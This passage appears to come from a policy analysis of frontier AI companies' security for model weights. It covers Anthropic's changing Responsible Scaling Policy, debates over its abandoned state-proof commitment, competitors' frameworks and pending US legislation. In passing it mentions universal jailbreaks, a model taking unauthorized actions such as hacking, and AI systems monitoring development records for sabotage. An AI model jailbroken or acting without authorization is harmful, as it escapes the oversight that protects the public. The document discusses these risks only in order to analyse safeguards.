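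The first relevant change came in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires ASL-3 security to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state attacks that don't target Anthropic specifically, but not against "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines these insiders by their access rather than their skill, and includes anyone inside the company who has access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

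Anthropic gives its explanation in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). ASL-3 is mainly meant to prevent large numbers of people from misusing an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which works on many topics, than through theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights therefore didn't change the risk much.

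That reasoning holds if a thief keeps the model private or sells it to one buyer. It is weaker if the thief posts the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA, because anyone with enough hardware could then run the model without safeguards. Anthropic didn't give research speed as a reason for the change, but the narrower standard no longer required controls that stop people with legitimate access, and those controls slow researchers the most.

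Version 2.2 still required much stronger security for future models. Anthropic would need ASL-4 security, which should stop states from stealing the weights, before it trained or deployed a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic wrote that it believed the safeguards it required were achievable with enough investment and planning, and called on the whole industry to adopt them.

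On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which separated what the company would do itself from what it thought the industry should do, and moved security against states to the second list. In version 3.4, the latest revision, from July 2026, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for any developer whose models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons. It says it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally".

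| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own requirement for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | A recommendation for the whole industry, at roughly SL4 |
| If protection isn't ready | Anthropic won't train or deploy the model | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations that depend on its rivals, and may choose to delay in others |
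| Anthropic's own plans | Meet the required standard | Ambitious public goals, which it grades itself on |

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Aschenbrenner starts from the same problem and concludes that every company should accept the slowdown, while Anthropic concluded that it couldn't promise to accept it alone. These positions are compatible, because a company can support a rule for everyone and still refuse to follow it unless its competitors do too. Anthropic added that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

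Both promises to delay apply to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until it can too. Under the first promise, a company with a three-month lead could pause completely for at most three months. The second promise depends on evidence about competitors' security, which those competitors have good reason to keep secret.

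Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor that finds a much better protection, if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it didn't promise to delay its models to do this. Such a promise could spread a measure that is easy to adopt, such as a good secure interface, through the industry, but would do little to spread one that halves research speed.

Anthropic's security plans include unconventional research on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and a central record of all critical AI development work, which AI models would search for signs of theft or sabotage. The company says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that its published goals are not hard commitments, but it hopes they will still push teams to do work that requires sacrifices and goes against immediate commercial priorities.

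Anthropic's change to who can read its full risk reports is a small example of gradual tightening. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete text. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because some of the content is very sensitive and the company is growing. This probably hinders researchers only slightly, since most of them can still read most of the analysis.

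### Karnofsky and Habryka on the abandoned promise

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, gave a blunter explanation in his own name. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the thresholds for ASL-4 within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states in that time, except by pausing AI development, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He gave the example of making models available only in very limited settings.

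This is the strongest statement from anyone at a frontier company about what a company would lose by adopting state-proof security, and it implies a far larger loss than Aschenbrenner's 10%. But it is a judgement about reaching a very high level of security quickly, so we can't infer from it how much research would slow after a company had spent five years preparing. Karnofsky was also defending a decision to drop the requirement, although his reasoning fits RAND's view in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

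Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic should accept such a slowdown alone. He doubted that the race was a coordination problem, because he thought some companies just behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's appeal to the common interest won't persuade those companies. They might prefer a race where everybody has weak security to an agreement that keeps them in second place, and only an enforced rule would change what they do.

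Karnofsky also argued that the old promise made Anthropic's judgement of its own models less reliable. Deciding that a model had crossed the threshold could have forced the company to stop, so there was enormous pressure to decide that it hadn't. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. This is a real drawback of strict promises, but flexible goals carry the opposite risk, because a company can honestly report a serious danger and then carry on.

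Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agreed that the promise had been unachievable and said he had been telling people so for years. Attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades, and almost no large project has kept out state-backed hackers. He had therefore expected Anthropic to rewrite the ASL-4 requirement before having to meet it. According to Habryka, Anthropic employees dismissed this and told him that the company was on track to stop such hackers and would pause if it failed.

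Karnofsky and Habryka mostly disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that the people who first proposed such policies had suggested an exception for cases where competitors raced ahead. He accepts that Anthropic gave many people the impression of a firm commitment. Habryka considers the change a meaningful breach of a promise, because employees had repeatedly presented the policy to him as binding. Version 2.2 of the policy supports Habryka on how firm the commitment sounded. It describes a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, and that statement includes no exception for competition.

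Habryka also thought the promise had misled people about strategy. Some of them told him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China did. When he replied that China would simply steal the weights, they said it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If the weights can't be protected, moving faster may give China a better model to steal without extending the American lead. The same objection applies to anyone who rejects security measures because they would slow America down, since the months saved by skipping them help little if China steals the resulting model.

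A company shouldn't necessarily accept a slowdown to protect its weights. If China could steal them despite even a very expensive security programme, the company would lose both the research time and its lead. Habryka's argument therefore supports slowing AI development in general at least as much as it supports spending more on protecting weights.

Karnofsky also had doubts about prioritizing weight security, although he had promoted it himself. He still considered it extremely important, but had come to see how hard it was to achieve against the strongest attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 work had concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. He thought those limits were a pretty good bet, but worried that the company had neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it harder to attack in general.

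Brundage would disagree about the priority, since he thinks weights are the most practical thing to protect. They differ partly because they have different time frames in mind. Brundage is asking what governments and companies should develop together, while Karnofsky was deciding what one company's security team should do next. Basic improvements such as removing old permissions and fixing known flaws also protect the weights, and they slow researchers down much less than an isolated network would. A company can reasonably do them first, as long as it doesn't postpone the slow preparations for stronger protection.

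### Short delays and a slower race

By late 2026, Anthropic was voluntarily accepting some delays. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for its latest model and said it could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed the model's release and limited employees' use of it. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to the training itself.

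Anthropic wanted time to improve its protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model, such as hacking. The delay shows that a company in close competition can give up some time. It doesn't show that Anthropic would accept the same delay to protect its weights, because it wasn't a response to the risk of theft. A company slowed by 10% would lose about six weeks over 14 months, which is nearly half of a three-month lead. But a delay with an end date is easier to accept than a slowdown that continues for years, and Anthropic can stop after six weeks if its competitors don't follow.

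Amodei hoped companies would accept the slowdown. Johnson reports that Amodei wanted to show that responsible practices were possible and use market pressure to spread them, but that he wouldn't stand by while competitors overtook Anthropic. The company also planned to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train future ones.

Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. If they all agreed to this, the case against strict security would be much weaker. A company that had already decided to delay its next model by two months could use that time to move its research to an isolated network, and the move would not set it back any further relative to its competitors. It would still have to protect safety research from delays, because the extra months are worth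 less if the new restrictions mostly slow the people who are supposed to use that time.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI say about their rivals

The other two leading companies have also tied their safeguards to what competitors do. Google DeepMind warned in 2024 that stronger protection might slow innovation. In a February 2025 revision of its framework, it added that one company's security is worth much less to society if others don't adopt similar measures, and it presented its recommended security levels as a minimum for the whole field. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

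OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, deals with competition more directly. OpenAI said it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming the release and judging that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. For the most dangerous category of models, OpenAI said it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

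OpenAI's exception makes more sense for misuse than for theft. If anyone can already use a competitor's model without safeguards to design a weapon, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But a competitor's weak security doesn't make OpenAI's weights less valuable to a state that wants the best model, unless the competitor's model is just as good.

All three companies therefore allow themselves to do less if others do less. That is understandable for each of them, but each can then use the others to justify doing less. The exceptions don't specify how much research speed a company should give up before competition becomes an excuse, and none of the companies has published an estimate that would let outsiders judge.

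### Whether the law will require it

A law could impose the same security on every company, so that none could use competition as an excuse for weaker security. The state laws in force or about to take effect mostly require transparency instead. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by accurately describing modest security.

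A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with agencies on national security assessments and, Mills notes, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House had nevertheless given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. An audit could reveal weak security, but audits will create a common standard only if the auditors apply the same criteria to every company.

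Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it that week: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues write that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could then make good security a condition of approval. But a rule that applies only at release would come too late to protect the weights, because a spy can steal a model while the company is still training it or using it for its own research.

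Anthropic has suggested a federal framework that includes security requirements for model weights and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for government agencies to sort models into hazard levels, as they do with nuclear facilities, and to set the safeguards for each level within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. Hazard levels suit this problem well because a company could leave most of its research on weaker models unrestricted and accept a large slowdown only for the few models that justify it.

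Karnofsky observed that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without holding back the industry, so they find it much easier to require something that companies already do. A company that gets a strict measure working with a tolerable slowdown therefore makes it easier to impose that measure on its competitors. This gives the company a reason to go first with measures that slow it by a few per cent, but little reason to go first with one that halves its speed.

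American rules would solve only part of the problem. They would stop a careful company from losing its lead to a careless American one, and a thief could no longer pick the company with the weakest security. But they wouldn't slow China, so the United States would still give up 2.4 months in the example of a 10% slowdown, and the rules would still have to cut the chance of theft by about 20 percentage points to be worth it. An international agreement could change that. Anthropic suggests that developers bound by a credible common safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights, so they could all manage with less security and lose less research time.
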